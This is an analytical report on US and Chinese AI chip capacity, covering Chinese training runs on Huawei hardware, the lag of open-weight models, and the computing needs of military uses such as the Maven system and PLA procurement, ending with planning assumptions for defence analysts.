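H100-equivalents reflect only the second row, so a count in them may overstate the performance of Huawei's chips in training by up to twofold and somewhat understate it in inference. Cunningham's inference and training ratios come from an engineering model rather than side-by-side tests. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, independently used a ratio of four to one when answering investors' questions in July 2026, according to a leaked transcript.

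### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

Until recently, Chinese developers rarely trained models on Chinese chips. Epoch AI examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024.

DeepSeek's V4, released in preview in April 2026, is harder to interpret. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of its training, but "training" covers both pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, and post-training, in which developers refine it. Post-training consists largely of having the model produce answers and scoring them, so it resembles inference, which Huawei's chips do best. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham concludes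 that these could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of its post-training, but that there is no evidence that they did the pre-training.

Meituan made a much stronger claim on 30 June 2026, when it said it had trained and run LongCat-2.0 entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. *LongCat-2.0*, the company's published description of the model, adds that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days" and that engineers never had to go back to an earlier saved copy.

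The training formula can be used to test this. Meituan said its chips had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, which rules out Huawei's newer models and suggests the 910B or a similar chip. A 910B has a 16-bit peak of 376 teraflop/s. Cunningham estimates that the run needed 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips, which implies that the chips achieved 18% of their peak. Two million accelerator-days would mean about 15%, and three million about 10%. All three rates are plausible for Chinese hardware, so the claim is at least internally consistent.

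Meituan's description now uses "accelerator-days" where a copy from July 2026 has "accelerator-hours". Days fit the other figures better, because 910Bs would need more than 7 million accelerator-hours even at 100% of their peak, and about 41 million at 18%.

Several doubts remain:

- Meituan's description names no chip and gives no chip count. The figure of 50,000 comes from the company's announcement, and nobody outside has confirmed it.
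- The company has not disclosed how long the run took, what fraction of peak the chips achieved or how often they failed.
- If the chips were 910Bs, some may contain silicon from TSMC, as many 910Cs do. Epoch AI cites an estimate that TSMC made over 2 million pieces for the 910B. The run would then show that Chinese engineers can use such a cluster, but not that Chinese factories could replace it.
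- The model is good but not among the best. Meituan's own tests put it slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one coding benchmark, with 59.5 against 58.6, and well behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with 69.2. Cunningham reports that outside tests place it near smaller American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Meituan probably trained a very large model on Chinese chips, since the figures are consistent with each other and an engineer can explain each of them. The efficiency of the training run is unknown. A planner should no longer assume that a Chinese developer needs Nvidia chips to complete a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP.

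The next step up looks feasible but would require many chips. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DTs could complete a run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s could in theory do it in five days. Including experiments, a developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend chips for much of a year, which is a large share of the roughly 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to save their Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

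### How far apart the models are

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in chips. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The leading open-weight models are Chinese.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes each open model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the first publicly available closed model to reach that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

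The lag depends on the date as well as the models compared. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. An average varies less, and Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own general index.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the gap in offensive cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

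GLM-5.3 could still do harm despite being half a year behind. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

Published benchmarks may overstate how good open models are, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. The three-month figure is best read as the lag between released models on one index. The gap between laboratories is probably longer.

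Even a ten-month lag is shorter than we would expect from the gap in chips alone. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. If a model's quality depended only on computing power, and the leaders' computing power grew at that rate, a country with a seventh as much would be about 17 months behind. Other factors must therefore be shortening the lag.

### Why the gap in chips matters less than it seems

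More efficient training methods are part of the explanation. If all of LongCat-2.0's parameters had been active for every token, training would have taken 33 times as much computation. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 expert sections at a time. Cunningham estimates that its training took only about a quarter of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. These savings are real but easy to exaggerate, because a model with most of its parameters inactive is usually weaker than one of the same size that uses them all. American companies can also use these methods. Efficiency therefore explains how a follower can reach a given level with much less computation than it took a year earlier, but not why the leaders don't use their savings to move further ahead.

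The effect of a chip shortage also depends on how concentrated the chips are. A training run of Kimi K3's size would occupy 10,000 H100s for 80 days, less than 0.4% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025. A national shortage limits how many such runs Chinese developers can do, but a developer with enough chips can still complete one. It is hard to say how much larger the leading American runs are, because Epoch AI has had little data on the training of closed models since early 2025.

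Open-weight models let developers skip pre-training, the most expensive stage. DeepSeek updated its smaller V4 model at the end of July 2026 through additional post-training, without changing the model's design or size. DeepSeek says the updated model substantially outperformed the preview of its larger model on several coding and agent benchmarks. Any organisation with the skills could start from the same downloaded weights, so its chip count would be a poor guide to the quality of its final model.

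The most disputed explanation is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the answers came to 10 billion tokens, a figure invented for illustration, training a model with LongCat's 48 billion active parameters on them would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/3,500 of LongCat's pre-training compute.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict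 customers from using their models' outputs to build competing ones. Reuters cited an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Neither account is neutral, because companies on both sides have money at stake. Anthropic, for example, urges the US government to disrupt distillation and tighten chip controls, which would also hold back its competitors. The cases above suggest that distillation is one factor among several, since efficient designs and additional post-training both bring gains without it. Distillation can bring a model close to its teacher but helps much less in surpassing it.

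Better evidence may come soon. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how the US government and American AI companies acted in November against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. If the lag grows well beyond its recent range during 2027, Chinese developers probably depended heavily on at least one of the three, but it will be hard to tell which because the restrictions began at the same time.

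### What a lead in total computing still buys

A country with a seventh of the chips can build a model only months behind, but RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that the rest of the American lead still matters. It predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep a more important advantage in total computing. The first prediction was premature, judging by the lags measured in late 2026, but the second has held up.

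Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that computing power determines how much work a country can get out of its AI models. He puts the US advantage over China in computing power at nine to one. As AI improves, he argues, this will increasingly give the US an advantage in speed and manpower, with more AI researchers, more experiments running in parallel, and more AI workers across the economy and, if needed, the armed forces.

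Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with the larger V4 model, counting both the text it reads and the text it writes. If an AI agent working all day used 100 million tokens (an invented figure), the chips could run 31,000 to 48,000 agents. A rival with nine times the capacity and an equally good model could run about 280,000 to 430,000. The difference matters most for work that splits into many independent pieces, such as searching code for flaws, and least for a single hard problem that one agent can solve.

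Shortages of computing power already affect Chinese companies. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). The company was about to release the model's parameters, which would let other organisations run Kimi K3 on their own chips. Publishing a model is therefore a partial substitute for computing power, because it helps the model spread but does not give its developer more chips for research.

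A lead in total computing matters less if the leading laboratories cannot use most of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. These three and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's capacity. Much of the rest runs recommender systems, other companies' models and AI for fields such as biology. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

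This weakens the simplest version of the argument, that every American chip adds to the lead in advanced AI. But Chinese developers don't control all of their country's chips either, so the ratio of chips between the two countries' laboratories may still be close to the ratio between the countries. American capacity can also move to whoever pays for it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's first large data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The chips outside the leading laboratories are therefore better understood as a reserve that is expensive to draw on because other customers are using them.

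The reserve may not last. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's computing capacity, and their capacity quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply of new chips.

Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computing while the United States could not. On paper, that would have been a serious possibility at the end of 2025, when Chinese companies had 2.8 million H100-equivalents available, almost two-thirds more than OpenAI's 1.7 million. Pooling would have helped far more with running agents than with one large training run. But if OpenAI's capacity quadruples again in 2026, as Epoch AI thinks likely, it will reach about 6.8 million, well above the roughly 4 million that all Chinese companies together could use by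 then, even if they kept every chip they rent abroad.

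## Judging what military uses require

A country can have far less computing power than the United States and still have enough for a particular military task. A planner therefore needs to compare the country's computing power with what the task requires, as the Stanford analysts did for supercomputers in the 1990s. A few dozen AI chips can serve a headquarters staff, but training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips running for months.

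### Four groups of uses

| Use | Approximate computing needed | What usually runs short first |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating nuclear weapons or hypersonic flight | From about one teraflop/s to over an exaflop/s at 64 bits, depending on the problem | Memory speed, and test data to check the results |
| Running an existing model for staff or intelligence work | 20 to a few hundred H100s per 1,000 people using it at the same moment | Memory |
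| Adapting a model, or training a small one for sensors and drones | One to a few hundred H100s, for days or weeks | Suitable data |
| Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time | At least 20,000 H100s for about 200 days | Chips at a single site |

The last row uses Cunningham's estimate for a whole programme like Kimi K3's, and the leading American programmes are probably larger.

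The Pentagon's building plans are a second guide. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described three sizes of site to a House subcommittee in May 2026. The last two columns of the table below convert his figures into H100-equivalents, using the ratios of chips to power at SpaceX's Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger site.

| Planned site | Purpose | Power, megawatts | At Colossus 2's ratio | At Horinger's ratio |
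|---|---|---|---|---|
| National centre | Training the largest models on classified data | 100 or more | 118,000 | 48,000 |
| Regional centre | Adapting models to regional data | 10 or more | 12,000 | 4,800 |
| Portable unit | Analysing drone video and signals near the fighting | up to 1 | up to 1,200 | up to 480 |

These sizes, from *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), are not minimum requirements. Many users would share each site, and the Pentagon was asking Congress for money to build the sites.

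### Simulating weapons

Designers simulate what they cannot easily test, such as an ageing nuclear warhead. The US nuclear weapons agency led the world in developing the first teraflop/s and petaflop/s machines for this purpose, according to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023). The agency then helped to develop the first American exascale machines.

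The older machines are now easy to match. ASCI Red, the fastest machine of 1997, was slower on Linpack than a single H100. Matching an exascale machine would take roughly 26,000 H100s running at the speed they reach in Microsoft's Eagle. But memory speed often limits weapons simulations, and the National Academies found that it had fallen increasingly behind arithmetic speed. A Linpack score therefore overstates what a machine can do for a weapons designer. American laboratories can also check their simulations against the results of more than a thousand nuclear tests, which a new nuclear state could not get by adding hardware.

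Hypersonic vehicles fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The air around them gets hot enough to break its molecules apart, so a simulation has to model chemical reactions as well as airflow. A simulation with a billion cells, a million time steps and 10,000 operations per cell at each step (invented figures) would require 10¹⁹ operations. A one-petaflop/s machine that achieves 1% of its rated speed, as LineShine does on the HPCG benchmark, would need about 12 days. LineShine would need less than eight minutes. The smaller machine can still be used to study a design, but LineShine could simulate some 2,000 variants in the same 12 days.

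The Washington Post reported in April 2021, citing former US officials and Western analysts, that a supercomputer at a Chinese military aerodynamics centre was simulating heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles. Phytium, a Chinese company, designed the processors, and the US government restricted exports to it that month. The public evidence on nuclear weapons is less specific. The National Academies cite credible evidence that China was the first country to deploy exascale machines and did so for its own national security aims. But analysts cannot infer from a machine's existence which programs its owners run on it.

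### Running a model for a thousand users

At two operations per active parameter, a model with 40 billion active parameters, slightly fewer than LongCat-2.0 has, needs about 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to produce a token. If 1,000 people use it at once and each receives 50 tokens a second, the chips must perform:

> 1,000 × 50 × 8 × 10¹⁰ = 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

An H100 running at 20% of its 16-bit peak performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the job takes about 20 H100s. If one employee in twenty is waiting for an answer at any moment, those chips could serve an organisation of 20,000.

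Memory requirements can raise the number of chips needed. The chips have to store the whole model, including the parameters it doesn't use for a given token. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at 8 bits each, which requires 13 H100s. The chips also store intermediate results for every open conversation, so the model doesn't have to reread the text for each new token. If a long conversation takes up 5 gigabytes (an invented figure), 1,000 of them take up 5 terabytes. The total of 6 terabytes would fill 75 H100s.

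Memory speed also matters. An H100 needs about 12 milliseconds to read 40 billion parameters, and in that time it could do the arithmetic for almost 150 tokens. If it serves one person, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Operators avoid this by answering many people at once, so one reading of the parameters serves them all. The assumed 20% is therefore reasonable for a busy headquarters but not for a small unit, which needs the same 13 chips to store the model even if it has only ten users.

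Intelligence work also involves much more reading than writing. If the model reads ten tokens for each one it writes, and the chips achieve 40% of their peak while reading, the reading adds about 100 H100s to the original 20. The requirement is still in the low hundreds, less than a hundredth of the 20,000 H100-equivalents in the invented claim about Country A.

### Adapting a model or training a small one

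Developers adapt a finished model by training it a little further on specialised data. Suppose an intelligence service has a billion tokens of intercepted messages. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on them would take 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Eight H100s running at 35% of peak could do this in about a day.

Memory is again the obstacle. Adjusting every parameter takes around 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips also hold the corrections and their running averages. A trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of about 200 H100s. Engineers can avoid most of this memory use by adjusting only a small set of added parameters, but this usually reduces quality somewhat.

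A model that recognises vehicles in drone video is much smaller. If learning from one image takes 3 × 10¹¹ operations, and developers show the model a million images a hundred times each (invented figures again), one H100 can finish the training in about a day. The drone then runs the model on a small onboard chip that no estimate of H100-equivalents includes. A planner who wants to know whether an enemy can build such drones will learn almost nothing from the enemy's data centres, and more from finding out whether the enemy has a million labelled pictures of the right vehicles.

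Few armed forces need to train a frontier model, since they can buy or download one. The main exception is a military that wants a large model trained on secret data from the start, which the Pentagon's planned national centres are meant to produce.

### What the US military used in Iran

The best public figure for military use of language models comes from the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven had over 100,000 users in September, up from about 50,000 in January, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Every US regional command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The system grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone video. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, it combined radar signals, satellite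 and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens during the war, a Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). The article wrongly defines tokens as mathematical operations, but its comparison with chatbot use fits the normal meaning. Twenty billion tokens a day is about 230,000 a second. With the model and efficiency assumed above, about 93 H100s could produce them if demand were constant. If the busiest hour had five times the average load and the model were five times as large, it would take about 2,300 H100s.

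US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days with Maven's help. A military could therefore run language models on this scale with a tiny fraction of a large country's chips. The figure does not cover everything Maven does, because tokens are a poor measure of the computing used to analyse video and satellite images. It also does not show how much the AI contributed to the strikes. Stanley told Congress that the system had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but he is responsible for the programme.

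The Pentagon's general AI service, GenAI.mil, has many more users. It had more than two million in one week, according to the September figure reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). A heavy user uses up to 250,000 tokens a day, according to Breaking Defense. If all two million used that much on the same day, they would need about 2,300 H100s on average, again assuming a model with 40 billion active parameters.

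### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their requests to suppliers. A request for chips does not prove that the PLA bought them, and even a confirmed purchase does not prove that the PLA received or used them.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) is the broadest study. The researchers collected more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and read a large subset closely. One unit wanted software to control more than 80 aircraft at distances of over 200 miles. Most of the requests they reviewed had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the projects were experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems and could not tell which projects had produced anything that worked.

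The data company WireScreen looked for specific chips in over 3,800 tenders from 2019 to 2025. It found 540 requests for particular models, nearly half of them for Nvidia's A100 and A800. The company's summary, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), states that the PLA "continued acquiring" such chips. The Wire China, reporting on the same study, says more cautiously that the records do not show whether the controlled chips reached the military.

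| Source | What the documents establish | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | PLA units asked for AI tools of many kinds | That the tools worked or entered service |
| WireScreen's study | PLA units and academies named specific chips 540 times | That controlled chips arrived |
| C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) | Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 | That the chips served military projects |
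| Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* | Companies won PLA contracts for tools based on DeepSeek's models | How widely units use the tools |

The purchases that C4ADS found cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip, a plausible price for genuine restricted chips. The total is a minimum, because buyers often hid the chips inside large mixed orders.

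Some individual requests suggest how much computing military work needs. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory that asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using language models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, retraining the larger model would take 1.12 terabytes of memory, and 16 H100s have 1.28. The laboratory may have wanted to adapt the model, or it may simply have ordered two standard eight-chip servers. Another unit asked to rent 10 million core-hours of supercomputing, enough to run about 4,600 processor cores for three months.

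The PLA also has domestic suppliers. Cheung and Lau describe one contractor, 100 Trust, whose AI hardware is based mainly on Huawei chips and whose defence contracts are worth tens of millions of renminbi. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that Reuters reviewed tenders and patents and found that PLA affiliates sought and used Huawei chips, though Reuters could not verify all the tenders behind Cheung and Lau's work.

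An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". Nvidia has a reason to say this because it wants permission to sell in China, and the shortage of chips at Chinese AI companies casts doubt on the "millions to spare". But it is plausible that China has enough domestic chips for most of the military uses described here. Huawei alone made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, and a few thousand would be enough to run a language-model service like Maven's.

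Together, these public documents account for hundreds of chips, perhaps a few thousand. They cannot establish an upper limit, because secret programmes do not publish their purchases. McFaul and Bresnick say their evidence does not allow them to assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips.

### A country's chips and its military's chips

The United States holds most of the world's AI computing capacity, yet its military and intelligence agencies are short of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the administration had asked Congress for $9 billion, partly to prepare intelligence agencies' data centres for Nvidia's newest chips, and was moving another $800 million to get computing sooner. FedScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion for a new AI Arsenal* reports that the Pentagon has requested $29.5 billion for fiscal 2027 for the network of sites that Stanley described. Budget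 documents quoted by DefenseScoop describe what the department funds now as "scattered clusters" of graphics processors.

The cause is security. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, explained in Harper's report that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. Secret work needs guarded buildings, separate networks and cleared staff, which ordinary commercial data centres lack. The same is presumably true in China, where nobody outside the government knows how many chips the PLA has in secure sites. An estimate made by multiplying China's national total by a guessed military share would therefore look more precise than it is.

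A state can, however, redirect civilian capacity, most easily by paying for it. In June 2026 the US Justice Department told a court that computing at the AI company xAI supports military operations, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. The department was defending the gas turbines that power an xAI site against an environmental lawsuit, so it had reason to stress the military role. Governments can also compel owners to provide capacity. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law allows the state to requisition civilian property, and the US Defense Production Act allows the president to put defence orders ahead of commercial ones.

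Redirecting even a small share of the computing power in China would be enough for many military tasks. One per cent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents estimated to be inside the country at the end of 2026 is 28,000. Assuming 20 chips per 1,000 users, that would serve 1.4 million people at once. A large training run, however, would require the state to take over most of a single large site.

How quickly a state can do this depends on the work. An army could probably start running a downloaded model on unclassified material within days of getting access to a commercial site. Work on classified data takes longer because the site needs new security. Stanley says new Pentagon infrastructure normally takes three to five years, though a government at war might accept weaker security.

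Civilian sites are also exposed to attack. Early in the war, Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Stanley. A military that relies on a few large commercial sites may start a war with ample computing and lose much of it within days.

### Where scale does decide

Computing requirements rise steeply when software agents do the work, because they can run all day without a person typing. By May 2026, GenAI.mil had deployed over 60,000 agents. Most are probably simple helpers that run occasionally. Suppose each worked continuously and used 100 million tokens a day, the hypothetical rate from the comparison of national capacities. They would need about 28,000 H100s, or 300 times Maven's peak. A million such agents would need more than 450,000 H100s, which only a few countries could supply.

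Militaries could use that many agents to search code for flaws and read every intercepted message. Scale may also determine the pace of AI-driven research. Much of the computation used to develop a model already goes into experiments, and if AI systems design more of them, a shortage of chips to run them could limit progress more than a shortage of scientists.

The case for a decisive advantage still rests mostly on arguments like Parrack's rather than on results. In the Iran war, a military with a large lead in computing used AI heavily, but the measured language-model use would have fitted on a few thousand chips at most. No public example shows one military defeating another because it ran more AI agents. A planner should treat scale as a serious advantage for code analysis, mass surveillance and research. Confidence in this should be moderate for the first two and lower for weapons research,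 where physical tests also take time.

Extra agents also cannot supply ammunition. Harper reported that Stanley questioned whether US supply chains could sustain strikes at the Iran campaign's rate for months or years.

### What more chips do not supply

Maven took years to become useful, and computing was only part of the reason. Stanley told Congress that good image-recognition models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow", in which analysts turned between eight unconnected screens. The project's engineers had to sit with military staff, study how they made decisions and connect separate sources of data, and a rival that buys the same chips still has to do this work.

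Data can also be wrong. On the first day of the Iran strikes, an attack killed at least 175 people at a school next to a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because of outdated intelligence, according to Breaking Defense. Critics cited by the Arms Control Association blame over-reliance on AI for targeting errors. Faster processing does not correct outdated records, and it can leave people less time to notice them.

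Chinese military researchers have similar worries about testing. Cheung and Lau quote researchers who reported that DeepSeek's models responded at uneven speeds, gave results that were hard to reproduce on a disrupted network, and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. The researchers had also tested the models on small samples. More computing would allow more simulated tests, but the quality of a simulation is limited by the real combat data behind it, and China has not fought a major war since 1979.

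Trained people are scarce in both countries. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants AI decision aids partly because it distrusts its officers' judgement, but those same officers would have to recognise when the software is wrong. GenAI.mil had 1.2 million users in May 2026 but had trained only a little over 30,000 people.

Money for software can run out even when a government is spending heavily on hardware. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that US commands buy most of their AI tools from the same accounts that fund training and maintenance, and that the Iran war had drained those accounts. Lackey acknowledges that his company sells such tools, but the tools do compete with training and maintenance for money.

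It is easy to take too much reassurance from these limits. In 2000 the US government justified looser controls on computer exports partly by telling Congress that military applications needed more than hardware and that most countries were unlikely to use fast machines well. GAO found the justification inadequate, and the second Stanford study, on which officials had relied, gave no basis for such confidence. A planner also needs evidence to assume that a rival with the chips lacks the data or the people.

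## Writing and revising the planning assumption

Analysts who accept similar figures for AI chips still disagree about what planners should assume. Some would assume that a rival can get computing power comparable to that of the United States. Others expect a lasting shortfall, and still others think the rival has enough for most tasks, though less than the United States. Most of the debate concerns China, where the evidence is best.

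### The case for assuming comparable access

Computing technology spreads despite export controls. The US government raised its licensing threshold for computers nearly a thousandfold in about a decade because it could not maintain the old one. RAND supports the current controls on AI chips but lists repeated failures. Errors in the 2022 limits let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800, and blacklisted Chinese firms built physical bridges to neighbouring factories that could still receive foreign chipmaking tools. A single failure let Huawei obtain about 3 million chip dies from TSMC through a proxy company, equivalent to roughly 1 million H100s. Counts of Huawei's output already include these dies.

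Trade records suggest that the leaks continue. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures for trade with Taiwan. According to Nanos and colleagues, China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Ordinary servers explain some of the gap, but servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which points to AI hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His admission is more credible because it was against his company's interest.

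It is easier to defend the claim that controls delay China's access to computing power without preventing it than the claim that China's total equals America's today, which few people make. If controls only delay access, a planner preparing for a war in 2030 would assume that China will by then have at least as much computing power as the United States has now.

### The case for a lasting shortfall

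CFR compared Huawei's and Nvidia's production plans. In its high scenario, Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, yet its output of computing power still falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. The computation needed to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018.

RAND compares AI chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many products or sell them everywhere. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), predicts that China's mix of smuggled, modified and domestic chips will no longer be enough once a single model needs millions of chips, perhaps by 2030.

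Later estimates allow a partial check of CFR's forecast. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches CFR's high scenario and is double its median scenario. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, 1.5 million chips, falls between the two scenarios. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output is still just under 4% of Nvidia's, as in the high scenario. CFR's median scenario had too few Chinese chips, but CFR's main conclusion about the gap in computing power has held so far.

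### The case for enough without parity

Many tasks need a roughly fixed amount of computing, and once a rival has that amount, a larger American total does not stop it from doing them. CSIS compares this to nuclear deterrence, which doesn't require equal arsenals. It argues that the decisive question is whether China can gather enough chips for one leading laboratory. It also argues that China could already match the largest American clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips.

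CSIS also thought China might keep pace as American clusters grew to 300,000 to 500,000 chips. There is no public sign that it has. The largest Chinese sites that Epoch AI has found hold roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 has more than a million. CSIS's argument is much stronger for military tasks that need only hundreds or a few thousand chips.

### Where the three positions part

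| Question | Comparable access | Lasting shortfall | Enough without parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the hidden supply matter? | It is large and hard to stop | It is too small to close the national gap | It matters if it gives an actor enough for a task |
| How fast will Chinese production grow? | Fast enough to catch up eventually | More slowly than American production | Fast enough to meet fixed needs |
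| Does total capacity or the best model matter more? | The best model, which a follower can nearly match | Total capacity | It depends on the task |

The size of China's hidden chip supply is disputed, but even a very large one would not make the national totals comparable. Nanos and colleagues put the restricted Nvidia chips in China at over 1.5 gigawatts. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, that would be about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025. Older chips need more power for the same computing, so the true number would be lower. Using 1.8 million anyway would raise the estimate for chips inside China at the end of 2026 to about 4.1 million H100-equivalents. With another million rented abroad, China would have access to 12% of a world stock of at least 43 million.

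It could still overturn a claim about a smaller amount. The same trade records show at least $11 billion in suspicious shipments in 2026. At about $18,000 each, that would buy about 600,000 H100-equivalents, thirty times the amount in the Country A example. Some of those shipments may have stayed in Southeast Asia. SemiAnalysis, where Nanos and colleagues publish, also sells supply-chain data, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

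The disagreement over production is partly about whether to measure Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's or in absolute terms. Huawei can fall further behind Nvidia and still make enough chips for every military task short of training a frontier model. Whether total capacity or the best model matters more depends on how well the work splits into independent pieces.

On present evidence, the best starting assumption for most military uses is "enough without parity". For the largest training runs and for running very large numbers of agents, it is "lasting shortfall". Comparable access is a reasonable assumption for a particular task, but not for national capacity.

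### Do export controls slow China or speed its self-reliance?

Chip sellers often argue that the controls help China. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Huang called export control "a failure" in May 2025. He argues in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* that giving up such a large market pushes China towards self-sufficiency.

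Huang's company, Nvidia, has a great deal to gain from looser rules. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge when the US government restricted the H20, and that Huang expected China to become a $50 billion market within two or three years. The decision to allow H200 sales followed months of his lobbying, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, also says that American pressure made China's chip industry grow faster, according to OKDiario's *Washington tried to slow China's chips* (2026), but he too has an interest, because Huawei sells chips that replace Nvidia's.

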